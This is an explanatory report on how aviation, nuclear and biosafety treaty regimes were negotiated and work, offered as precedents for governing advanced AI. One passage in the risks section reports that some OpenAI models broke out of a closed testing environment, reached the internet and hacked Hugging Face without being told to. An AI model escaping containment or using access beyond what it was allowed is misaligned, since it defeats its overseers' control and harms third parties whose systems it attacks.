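# International safety standards for nuclear power, aviation and biosafety as precedents for advanced AI

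## Nuclear, aviation and biosafety regimes in outline

International safety standards are rules that states agree on for technologies whose accidents can kill many people or cause damage across borders. Since the 1940s, states have agreed on them for civil aircraft, nuclear power plants, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and genetically modified organisms. Governments and AI companies now want similar standards for AI, and two agencies are often suggested as models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets global standards for aviation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards and separately checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

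The current debate began with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which three of the company's founders called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee the most powerful future systems. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that AI may need its own international institution and named the IAEA as one example (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Nine days earlier Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had instead pointed to civil aviation as a model (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026).

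The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts how the UN Secretary-General backed OpenAI's idea, others then proposed bodies modelled on ICAO or the UN's climate science panel, and the search for a single institution faded in less than a year. It notes that people who listed such analogies had seldom examined them in detail. The subject had returned by autumn 2026, when AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Whether nuclear power, aviation or biosafety offers AI a usable precedent depends on how each regime works, starting with the kind of rules it contains.

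### Treaty duties, adopted standards and guidance

A technical safety standard is a written requirement for the design, operation or oversight of a hazardous technology, meant to keep the risk of accidents below an accepted level. It may concern equipment, such as runway lighting or a reactor's backup power supply, or people. ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* includes personnel and procedure in its definition alongside equipment, so the definition covers pilot training as well as wing strength. Under ICAO's test, a requirement is a Standard if its uniform application is "recognized as necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation".

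How detailed a rule is and how firmly it binds a state are different matters. A treaty duty binds every state that ratifies the treaty, but treaties are slow to amend, so their drafters tend to keep them general. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of ICAO, commits its members to work toward "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. It gives no runway dimensions. Its drafters left that kind of detail to ICAO's Council, a body of elected member states, which adopts standards and adds them to the Convention as annexes. There are now 19 annexes, by the count in IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, an explainer from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. (SARPs are Standards and Recommended Practices, ICAO's name for the rules in the annexes.)

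A standard that an agency adopts under a treaty falls between a binding rule and a voluntary guideline. ICAO standards, for example, apply by default, but a state that cannot or will not follow one must notify ICAO of a "difference", a formal statement of where its own rules depart from the standard. ICAO then passes the notice on to all other members.

Those who depart from voluntary guidance do not even have to explain why. ICAO also issues such guidance in its Recommended Practices, which it considers desirable rather than necessary and which states agree only to try to follow. Despite their name, the IAEA's safety standards are voluntary guidance for most purposes, as is the laboratory biosafety manual of the World Health Organization (WHO). Guidance can still gain legal force inside a country. If a national regulator copies an IAEA requirement into a power plant's licence, the operator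 must meet it or risk losing the licence.

### Safety, security and non-proliferation

Debates about AI often conflate three aims that the older regimes treat separately. Safety means preventing accidents, such as a pump failing, a pilot misreading an instrument, or a laboratory worker pricking a finger through a glove. Security means preventing theft and sabotage. Non-proliferation means preventing the spread of weapons, especially to states that might turn a civilian programme into a military one.

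Some measures serve more than one aim. A guarded fuel store, for example, hinders both theft and a weapons programme. Safety, security and non-proliferation rules differ mainly in whom they are meant to guard against. Safety rules are designed for an operator who wants the plant to run well but may fail. Security rules guard against intruders and disloyal employees. Non-proliferation rules have to allow for the possibility that the operator's own government is cheating, so the checks must come from outside the country. The aims can also conflict. Safety improves when operators tell one another about their faults, but security often requires them to keep that information secret.

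The three fields divide safety, security and weapons control differently. ICAO handles safety and has an annex on security, which covers hijacking and sabotage, but it has no weapons-control task. In biology, "biosafety" means preventing accidental exposure and release, "biosecurity" means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons themselves. The IAEA works on all three aims, which Lim (2025), speaking for Singapore at a UN disarmament committee, called "nuclear safety, security and safeguards". Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material to detect diversion to weapons.

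"An IAEA for AI" could mean either of two different institutions, because the agency does both safeguards and safety work. In its safeguards work, it has legal rights of access that states grant by treaty. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find, using seals, cameras and samples. They count fuel assemblies, for example, but do not check whether the emergency pumps would start. In its safety work, the agency writes standards, advises governments and organises reviews. Except in projects that the agency itself supports, its experts examine a reactor's safety only when the state invites them, and they cannot order changes.

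Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority over any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and set limits on deployment and levels of security. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable, and suggested that companies adopt parts of it voluntarily before individual countries made it law. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The authority would concentrate on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

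Tracking computing power resembles IAEA safeguards, with chips in place of uranium. Testing AI against safety standards is closer to the IAEA's separate work on nuclear safety, where the agency has no power of entry. An authority that could enter any large AI project and test it for safety would be stronger than the IAEA is in nuclear safety. Balakrishnan asked for less; in Garekar's account, the minister cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union for setting common technical standards, which an agency can do without inspectors.

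The same confusion affects how people judge the IAEA's record. In covering the OpenAI proposal, Quartz cited North Korea's expulsion of IAEA inspectors as a sign of the difficulties an AI regulator might face. The expulsion was a breakdown of safeguards, so it is a fair warning for anyone who wants compulsory inspection of AI projects, but it has little bearing on whether the agency's reactor standards prevent accidents.

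### The three regimes

The main hazard in aviation is the loss of an aircraft with everyone on board, and sometimes people on the ground. ICAO has 193 member states, nearly every country, and its main instruments are the Chicago Convention and its annexes. The Convention came into force in April 1947 and covers only civil aircraft, which under Article 3 excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service (ICAO, 1944). National civil aviation authorities, not ICAO, license pilots and ground airlines. Their work of licensing, inspecting and correcting operators is called safety oversight. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's certificates on condition that both meet the common minimum. Without it, an aircraft would need fresh approval in every country where it landed.

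Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactive material can escape and drift over other countries. The IAEA, which dates from 1957 and has about 180 member states, publishes safety standards that range from general principles through requirements to detailed guides. The binding instrument is a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. It applies to civil nuclear power plants on land and imposes broad duties, such as having an independent regulator and giving safety due priority. Its parties report on their own plants and question one another about them at regular meetings. In this system of peer review, other states or their experts examine a state's arrangements but cannot compel changes, and only the national regulator can license a plant or shut it down.

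No single agency oversees biosafety, which covers two separate hazards. The first is that a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or infects someone who works there. WHO has published guidance on this since 1983, and many countries sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, from ordinary teaching laboratories at level 1 to sealed suites for the most dangerous viruses at level 4. The guidance is binding only where a government has written it into law, and governments differ widely in how far they have done so. The second hazard is that living organisms with altered genes harm the environment or human health, such as when modified seeds spread beyond the field. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety of 2000, a treaty with more than 170 parties, addresses this hazard. Before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, the importing country has a right to notice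 and can refuse the shipment on the basis of a risk assessment. The United States, a major grower of modified crops, is not a party.

| | What binds states | Who checks | What can follow from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A treaty, plus detailed standards that apply unless a state notifies a difference | ICAO audits national authorities, and the authorities inspect operators | Other states can restrict or refuse the aircraft |
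| Nuclear power safety | A treaty with broad duties; the detailed standards are mostly voluntary | Other parties review national reports; expert missions come by invitation | Criticism from other states; orders from the national regulator |
| Biosafety | A treaty on modified organisms; guidance only for laboratories | National authorities, with no routine international inspection of laboratories | Penalties under national law; refusal of imports |

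In all three fields, international rules normally reach companies and laboratories through national authorities. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies the company commissioned from outside experts, draws on this pattern for AI. Microsoft describes industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance as layers that build on one another, and argues that deciding what functions an international institution should perform matters more than choosing an existing one as a model. This approach is more useful because a single agency, such as the IAEA, can perform several functions.

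### Which AI and which risks

"Advanced AI" here means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the stronger systems that developers build after them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer without a separate design for each task. OpenAI's 2023 text was about superintelligence, which the company defined as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI considered the risks of the models of the day comparable to those of other internet technologies. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out the company's later support for mandatory national requirements and compatible international standards for the handful of laboratories now building the most capable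 systems.

Balakrishnan's speech named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by rogue actors to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. Safety standards like those of the older regimes best fit the first. The technical term for much of it is misalignment, which Lehane defines as a model pursuing an objective "in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries", with no need for consciousness or malice. In July 2026, as Lee recounts, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Nobody had told them to, so in nuclear power terms this was an accident. A standard could address such events much as reactor rules address leaks, by requiring isolated test environments, monitoring, and tests that a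 model must pass before release.

Misuse falls partly under the other two aims, security and non-proliferation. A safety standard might require a developer to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen and, if it does, to build in refusals. Protecting the model's files from theft is a security measure, and deciding which countries or companies may have such a model is closer to non-proliferation. Technical standards mostly cannot address political and economic disruption. ICAO's annexes, for example, cover the airworthiness of jet airliners but have never covered their effect on the ocean liner business.

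## How ICAO and the IAEA were negotiated

ICAO and the IAEA both have less power than some governments wanted to give an international body. Australia and New Zealand proposed in 1944 that one internationally owned airline should fly the world's main routes. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. Governments agreed to neither plan. They settled for an aviation agency that sets technical standards and, in 1957, a nuclear agency that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects the projects it helps.

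### From Paris to Chicago

The first general treaty on flying was the Paris Convention of 13 October 1919. It recognised each state's sovereignty over its airspace, so foreign airlines needed permission to operate there. It also set up a permanent International Commission for Air Navigation, which could amend most of the technical annexes by a three-quarters vote that bound every member. The later ICAO system is less strict, because it lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. Many states never joined the Paris Convention. ICAO's history of the period counts 33 members out of roughly fifty states then in existence, and another 11 states that had ratified a separate convention signed at Havana in 1928. The United States joined the Havana convention but never ratified the Paris one.

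The Allies began planning a replacement during the Second World War. American factories were building transport aircraft while British ones concentrated on fighters and bombers, and British officials expected American airlines to dominate after the war. In January 1944 Cranborne, the minister responsible for relations with the Dominions, passed on the Washington embassy's estimate that American aims might include at least one round-the-world service and commercial entry into all major nations (*Cranborne to Commonwealth Government*, 1944). But Britain had bargaining power because long-distance aircraft had to refuel often and many of the landing places were in Commonwealth territory.

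There was little dispute over safety rules. In its invitation of 11 September 1944, which ICAO reproduces, the US government reported that earlier talks had shown "a substantial measure of agreement" on several subjects, including uniform operating and safety standards, but "some diversity of opinion" about how much economic power an international body should have.

Delegates from 52 states met at the Stevens Hotel in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944. They considered four plans. The Americans wanted airlines to compete freely, with the new body regulating only technical matters. Britain wanted international rules on the number of flights and on minimum fares. Canada proposed a strong regulator that would license routes, and Australia and New Zealand proposed a world airline. On the second day the conference chairman, Adolf Berle of the US State Department, offered the British a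 compromise. According to *British and American Plans*, a press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Berle suggested a convention on technical matters under a body that would only advise on economic questions, though its powers might grow later.

The technical committee meanwhile split into ten subcommittees, which in a few weeks drafted twelve annexes on subjects such as airworthiness, air traffic control and the licensing of crews. Few delegates objected to international rules on these subjects because, as Berle had explained to them, crews had to be able to land anywhere in the world and find signals and procedures they already knew.

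### The quarrel over commercial rights

The delegates argued about commerce in terms of five "freedoms of the air". The first is the right to fly over a country without landing, and the second is the right to land there for fuel or repairs. The third and fourth let an airline carry paying passengers from its home country to another and back. The fifth, on which long routes depended, lets it pick up passengers in a second country and take them on to a third. As the American Historical Association explained, an aircraft flying from New York to Calcutta without that right could not refill the seats of passengers who got off along the way, and such routes had lost money before the war unless governments subsidised them heavily.

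Britain would discuss the fifth freedom only with limits on how many flights each country's airlines could run. It proposed dividing the flights according to how much traffic boarded in each country. Papers Past's *Air Transport* reports that American delegates thought this would be unfair if it counted Americans flying home on return tickets towards the British share.

By 20 November the talks had stalled, and Roosevelt and Churchill took over by telegram. In a message of 22 November, summarised in the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1944), Churchill complained that the trouble came from proposals made after the delegations had reached agreement on 17 November. If the Americans could not confirm that agreement, he wrote, the conference should settle what it could and postpone the rest. Roosevelt warned that Congress might become less generous with Lend-Lease, the American programme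 of wartime aid, but Churchill did not give way.

The conference then did roughly what Churchill had suggested. It adopted the Chicago Convention and the draft annexes, and moved the commercial freedoms into two separate, optional agreements. Many states accepted the first two freedoms, but few accepted all five. According to ICAO, Roosevelt and Churchill both considered the conference a failure because it had not settled routes and market shares.

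British and American negotiators returned to the matter in Bermuda between 15 January and 11 February 1946. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records two main problems: control over fares and traffic, and civil use of American military bases on British territory. The delegates had essentially agreed on fares and traffic by 26 January. TIME's *The Air Clears* reported that the Americans accepted minimum fares on North Atlantic routes, set by the airlines' association and reviewed by both governments. In return, the British stopped trying to limit the number of American flights and dropped their opposition to the fifth freedom. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that other pairs of countries copied the agreement, and commercial rights have rested mainly on bilateral deals ever since.

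Two governments could exchange concessions on fares and flights in a way that 52 could not. The delegates at Chicago took the commercial dispute out of the main treaty, which kept it from delaying the technical standards.

The Soviet Union took no part in this. TIME reported that Moscow called its delegates home after they had reached Winnipeg, officially because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were attending. Technical standards do not seem to have been the obstacle. Papers Past's *American Victory* reports that in August 1944 the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, had announced a preliminary understanding with Moscow in favour of an authority with technical and consultative functions. American officials gave another explanation in the Greymouth Evening Star's *Post-War Aviation* (1944), saying that the country lay off the main air routes, had little to gain, and might lose by letting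 foreign aircraft fly over it.

The conference left a seat on ICAO's first council empty in case the Soviet government changed its mind. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, when its airline, Aeroflot, was already flying to New York. The aviation system had worked for 26 years without the world's largest country by area. A weapons treaty could not have worked that way, since any major power that stayed outside could have built bombs.

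### The Baruch Plan

The atomic negotiations began with a wider ambition. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson) notes that the UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the US proposal to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The committee asked a group of consultants for a plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the group, which finished in March 1946.

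The consultants had concluded that inspection alone would not work. A country with its own uranium mines and enrichment plants could always divert some material to bombs, and inspectors would have to catch it in the act. They therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work. If no state could lawfully run a uranium mine, finding one would prove a violation. States would keep their power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a weapon from it, which the consultants wrongly believed was possible. They also planned to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that no single state would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

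Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative, rewrote the plan before presenting it to the commission on 14 June 1946. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His version gave private companies more of the mining and refining and added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to stop states from using their Security Council vetoes on atomic matters.

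The order of concessions caused much of the trouble. Baruch's plan began with an international survey of Soviet uranium and facilities. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end and could keep making them through most of the process. If it pulled out halfway, it would have learned Soviet secrets and lost little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, then the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

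The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy existing ones. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States at once, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building bombs in secret.

Baruch put much of his effort into the argument over the veto. His critics, who included Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought it was the wrong issue to fight over. They argued that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could either go to war or do nothing, however the Security Council voted.

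In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions amounted to a refusal. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American and Soviet governments were by then negotiating largely for propaganda. Both were also working on bombs, and the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949.

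Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown American military planners where to strike, and Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little need to trade it away. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. The argument is persuasive about the Soviet side, although historians have had far fewer Soviet documents than American ones.

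### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA Statute

By 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to offer, because the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. Its secrecy was also holding back American companies. According to RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, the US government changed its policy when it realised that continued limits on commercial use would leave the country behind.

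President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller bargain than the Baruch Plan to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in the speech now called "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would each contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store and guard the material and use it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Eisenhower stressed that governments could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection. Each could contribute a little at a time and keep its weapons, which removed the problem of sequence that had defeated the earlier plan.

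Soviet diplomats at first would not join the talks without a promise not to use atomic weapons. They also warned that reactors would produce plutonium that countries could put into bombs, a sound objection that the Americans had not thought through. The United States began drafting the IAEA statute with its allies anyway. The Soviet government then dropped its condition and joined the talks. In early 1956, twelve states, including the Soviet Union, India and Brazil, worked out a common text in Washington.

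When the full conference met in New York that autumn, the main dispute was between suppliers and recipients. India objected that inspections would apply to countries that needed help but not to the nuclear powers' own plants. The delegates kept the inspections but softened the agency's control over the plutonium from assisted reactors. Eighty-one states approved the Statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being in July 1957.

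Each successive plan gave the international agency less ownership of nuclear material. The Acheson-Lilienthal group wanted an authority that owned the world's uranium, and Eisenhower later wanted a shared stockpile. Under the Statute, members decide how much material, if any, to make available. Most countries that wanted a reactor soon bought one directly from the United States or another supplier, so the agency never became the main source of nuclear fuel.

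This also limited the IAEA's role in safety. Article III.A.6 of its Statute authorises the agency to establish or adopt safety standards. It must apply them to its own operations and to projects that use materials, services, equipment or information it has supplied, but can apply them to anything else only at a state's request. In the projects it assists, the agency can examine a reactor's design and require safety measures. If it had become the world's fuel supplier, these powers would have covered a large share of reactors. Because states bought fuel elsewhere, the binding standards covered few plants. Governments did not write a separate treaty on power plant safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994.

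The IAEA's Statute gives the agency a mandate to spread nuclear technology and to make sure that its help does not serve military purposes. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, write that the agency was created to promote peaceful uses.

Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, consider the IAEA's combination of assistance and inspection as a possible precedent. States without nuclear technology had a reason to accept inspectors because assistance came with them. But Soviet diplomats had warned in 1954 that civilian nuclear technology could help states build weapons. Law and Ho cite two statistical studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann in 2009 and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow in 2014, which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. That correlation may partly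 reflect countries that asked for help because they already wanted a bomb. Either way, the assistance that drew states into the agency also gave its inspectors more to monitor.

### What each side gained and gave up

| Negotiation | Party | Gained, or would have gained | Gave up, or would have given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1944 | United States | Uniform technical rules on routes its airlines expected to fly | A general grant of commercial rights |
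| | Britain | The same rules, and continued control over commercial access | An international regulator of flights and fares |
| Bermuda, 1946 | United States | The fifth freedom and no fixed limit on flights | Free competition on fares |
| | Britain | Minimum fares | Limits on American flights |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | United States | Early knowledge of Soviet resources and an end to the Soviet bomb project | Its bombs, in the last stage |
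| | Soviet Union | An eventual end to the American monopoly | Secrecy in the first stage, its bomb project, and its veto on atomic matters |
| IAEA Statute, 1956 | United States and Soviet Union | Influence over a growing industry, with no compulsory inspection of their own plants | Some material and expertise |
| | States without a nuclear industry | Access to reactors, fuel and training | Freedom from inspection in assisted projects |

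Mutual benefit explains the technical success at Chicago fairly well. A crew that flies to ten countries needs a signal to mean the same thing in all ten, and each country that adopts the common rule makes it more useful to the others. Commercial rights lack this mutual benefit, since a passenger on an American aircraft is one that a British airline has lost. The timing of Soviet accession is also consistent with this explanation, because common rules are more useful to a country whose airlines fly abroad.

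States had a weaker incentive to agree on nuclear safety in 1956. A reactor does not have to cross a border to operate, so a government could write its own rules without losing any trade. Britain opened Calder Hall, the first nuclear power station of industrial size, in the same month that delegates approved the Statute, and no large release from a power plant had yet drifted across borders. These conditions probably help explain why states accepted voluntary standards for their own plants.

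A shared interest was not enough to produce an agreement in 1946, however. Both superpowers would have been safer without an arms race, but few American leaders worried about one and Stalin did not seem to fear it. Even a government that feared an arms race would have had to expose itself to risk before it benefited. The IAEA Statute did not require this of either superpower.

A shock can put a bold proposal on the agenda, but in these cases it did not get one signed, so shock explains less than people often assume. Zaidi and Dafoe show that Hiroshima and the war made politicians take seriously a plan they would normally have dismissed, but the plan still failed. The Chicago conference met during the same war and produced a working agency without a comparable disaster in civil aviation, although the proposed world airline found no more support than international ownership of uranium did.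 The IAEA was created more than a decade after Hiroshima.

The strength of the leading state does not predict the outcomes well either. The United States had most of the world's transport aircraft in 1944 and all of its atomic bombs in 1946, and in both years it failed to get what it most wanted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Backovsky and Bryson give more weight to American leadership and credit Atoms for Peace with laying the groundwork for later nuclear governance.

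The two accounts are compatible if what matters is how a leading state uses its lead. Eisenhower offered fuel and reactors that other countries wanted, whereas Baruch asked the one serious rival to stop catching up. The leading states also kept privileged positions in both agencies. ICAO's first council reserved eight of its 21 seats for the major air operators, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board as guaranteed to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

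These cases are few, and they are not independent. All of them followed the same war, and the United States was the leading power each time. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early atomic period is in effect a single observation, and that one large accident of history could have changed the outcome. They therefore rely more on how officials reasoned along the way than on the plan's failure. In one alternative they imagine, Stalin, who lived until 1953, dies in the autumn of 1945. A historian has speculated that his successors might then have been more accommodating towards the United States.

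## How aviation standards are written and become binding

ICAO's technical rules change every year, while the treaty behind them changes rarely and slowly. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices (SARPs), and its Council can add to or amend them without any state ratifying the change. A state that objects to a standard can file a difference, but other countries do not have to accept aircraft or crews that fall short of the standard.

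### From proposal to rule

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Pilots crossing open ocean typically reported their position about every 30 minutes, according to 50SkyShades' *Changes are coming to keep planes from vanishing*, and an airliner can fly about 450 kilometres in that time. ICAO responded with a standard that requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes.

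ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists accident investigations among the sources of new standards, whose details are worked out by panels and working groups made up mostly of government and industry experts. In this case, much of the early work happened outside ICAO. Wings' *Delegates suggest new 15 minute real time tracking as standard* (2015) reports that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, set up a task force after the disappearance, and that its recommendations included the 15-minute tracking interval. ICAO's member states endorsed the idea at a safety conference in Montreal in February 2015.

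A draft normally goes next to the Air Navigation Commission, which has nineteen technical specialists. Governments nominate them and the Council appoints them under the Chicago Convention, formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944). The Commission is responsible for 17 of the 19 annexes, according to IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*. The Civil Aviation Authority of Poland says the Commission reviews a draft, invites comments from states and international organisations, reviews the draft again, and recommends it to the Council. ICAO's policy is to consult states before every vote unless the matter is urgent. For the tracking rule, ICAO used what its *States recommend new flight tracking performance standard* calls an expedited process, with the text due to reach governments before the end of the month.

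Article 54(l) makes the Council responsible for adopting standards, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote, or 24 of the Council's 36 members. The Council adopted the tracking standard in November 2015 as Amendment 39 to Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft.

After a vote, the Council submits the text to all member states. They have three months, or longer if the Council allows it, to register disapproval. If a majority (currently 97 of 193) object, the amendment fails. Otherwise it becomes effective, and a government that has not replied counts as having accepted it.

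An amendment becomes "effective" once the time for blocking it has passed, but nobody has to comply until a later "applicability" date, which gives governments time to change their own rules and airlines time to buy equipment. According to the explainer *ICAO Amendment Process*, the Council normally adopts amendments in March, and they become effective four months after its session ends. AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015) gave the dates for the tracking standard as March 2016 (effective) and 8 November 2018 (applicable).

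ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree* estimates that most proposals take about two years to reach adoption. The tracking standard was adopted nine months after the Montreal conference.

### Why states do not ratify each change

Changing the treaty itself is much harder. Under Article 94, two-thirds of the Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, must approve an amendment. At least two-thirds of member states must then ratify it, and it binds only those that do.

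In May 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner the previous year, the Assembly approved Article 3 *bis*, an amendment that bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It did not come into force until October 1998, and by June 2003 only 125 of the 188 parties had ratified it. Another amendment, which lets a country transfer responsibility for a leased aircraft to the country where the airline is based, took from 1980 to 1997 to come into force. Even a proposal to add four members to the Air Navigation Commission, which the Assembly approved in October 1989, was still not in force in mid-2003.

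Few governments openly opposed these changes. Ratification takes time in a national legislature, where an amendment about leased aircraft is seldom urgent. If each of the 12,000 SARPs needed ratification, many would be obsolete before they came into force, and different countries would be bound by different versions.

The drafters at Chicago avoided this by having states consent in advance. A state that ratifies the Convention accepts that the Council may amend the annexes under Article 90. A new standard then takes effect unless 97 governments object within a few months. Article 38 limits the power this gives the 36-member Council by allowing each state to avoid a standard on its own.

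### What "binding" means

In Article 37 of the Convention, states commit to uniform rules. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if the state finds it "impracticable to comply" or considers a different rule necessary, but it must notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has sixty days from adoption to give notice or explain what it plans to do.

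An ICAO standard is binding in that a state must either follow it or report that it does not. A state that does neither breaks the treaty. Reported differences are not always weaker rules, since ICAO also asks states to report where their rules are stricter. Article 38 does not require states to report departures from Recommended Practices, although ICAO urges them to do so.

Lawyers disagree about whether this makes the standards law. Albisinni (2022) describes them as highly effective although not formally binding. The Convention gives some support to both sides. Article 54(l) has the Council designate the standards as annexes merely "for convenience", which suggests they are not part of the treaty. But Article 84 lets a state bring a dispute about the annexes to the Council in the same way as a dispute about the Convention. The question matters less for an airline, which has to obey its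 own country's regulations either way.

States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. These rules cover how aircraft fly and manoeuvre, such as which of two converging aircraft must give way. A state makes its own rules over its own territory, but Article 12 commits it to keep them as close to ICAO's as possible. Article 12 applies ICAO's rules directly over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty and aircraft following different national rules could collide. National governments still enforce the rules, since each must make sure that aircraft on its register comply wherever they are.

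The exception covers only the rules of the air in Annex 2. The Council put the tracking standard in Annex 6, so states can file differences to it even though it concerns flights over the ocean. The boundary is not entirely settled, and in June 2025 an ICAO task force was still discussing with the Air Navigation Commission what counts as a rule of flight and manoeuvre.

### How meeting the minimum buys access

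Every aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness, in which its country of registration confirms that it is fit to fly. Its crew must carry licences issued or validated by the same country. Under Article 33, countries recognise each other's certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention.

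Suppose a Kenyan airline flies to twenty countries. If the Kenyan authority has approved its aircraft and pilots, that approval is enough for all twenty, as long as Kenya's requirements meet the ICAO minimum. The airline therefore has a commercial reason to want its government to keep up with ICAO standards, as does a manufacturer that hopes to sell the same aircraft in many countries.

The minimum also limits what governments can demand of foreigners. A country may set stricter requirements for aircraft on its own register, but it may not reject a foreign certificate on the ground that the requirements behind it are no stricter than ICAO's. This protects smaller countries, whose airlines might otherwise have to meet whatever requirements the countries with the largest markets set.

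Aircraft and crews that fall short of international standards lose this protection. Under Article 39, if an aircraft did not meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list every shortcoming. A pilot's licence must likewise list any part of the licensing standard the pilot does not meet. Under Article 40, such aircraft and pilots may fly internationally only with the permission of each state they enter. A government can therefore lawfully file a difference and still make it harder for its airlines to fly abroad.

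Under Article 41, a new airworthiness standard applies only to aircraft types whose prototypes are submitted for certification at least three years after the standard is adopted. Manufacturers can accept new standards more readily when they do not have to redesign existing models, but older designs then stay in service for decades.

Article 33 does not give an airline the right to sell tickets on a route, since under Article 6 a scheduled service also needs the permission of the country it flies to. Article 33 covers certificates and licences but not all of an airline's operations, so it supports a rule such as 15-minute tracking less directly. For operating rules, a country can rely on Article 11, which lets it apply its own regulations to all aircraft in its territory if it treats every nationality alike.

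The Convention also does not specify how one government can check whether another's certificates meet the minimum. ICAO's audits and the restrictions that American and European regulators place on some foreign airlines have since partly filled that gap.

### Four years and eight months

The 15-minute standard became applicable four years and eight months after MH370 disappeared. Agreeing on what to propose took eleven months, and consultation and the Council's vote took another nine. Airlines then had three years to prepare.

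The standard was originally due to apply in November 2016. According to 50SkyShades' *ICAO urges delay in compulsory airliner tracking*, an advisory group recommended in September 2015 that ICAO wait until November 2018 to give carriers more time, and the Council chose the later date. Aviation Today (2018) reported that most large airlines could already meet the requirement by then, but that does not show how many could have met it two years earlier.

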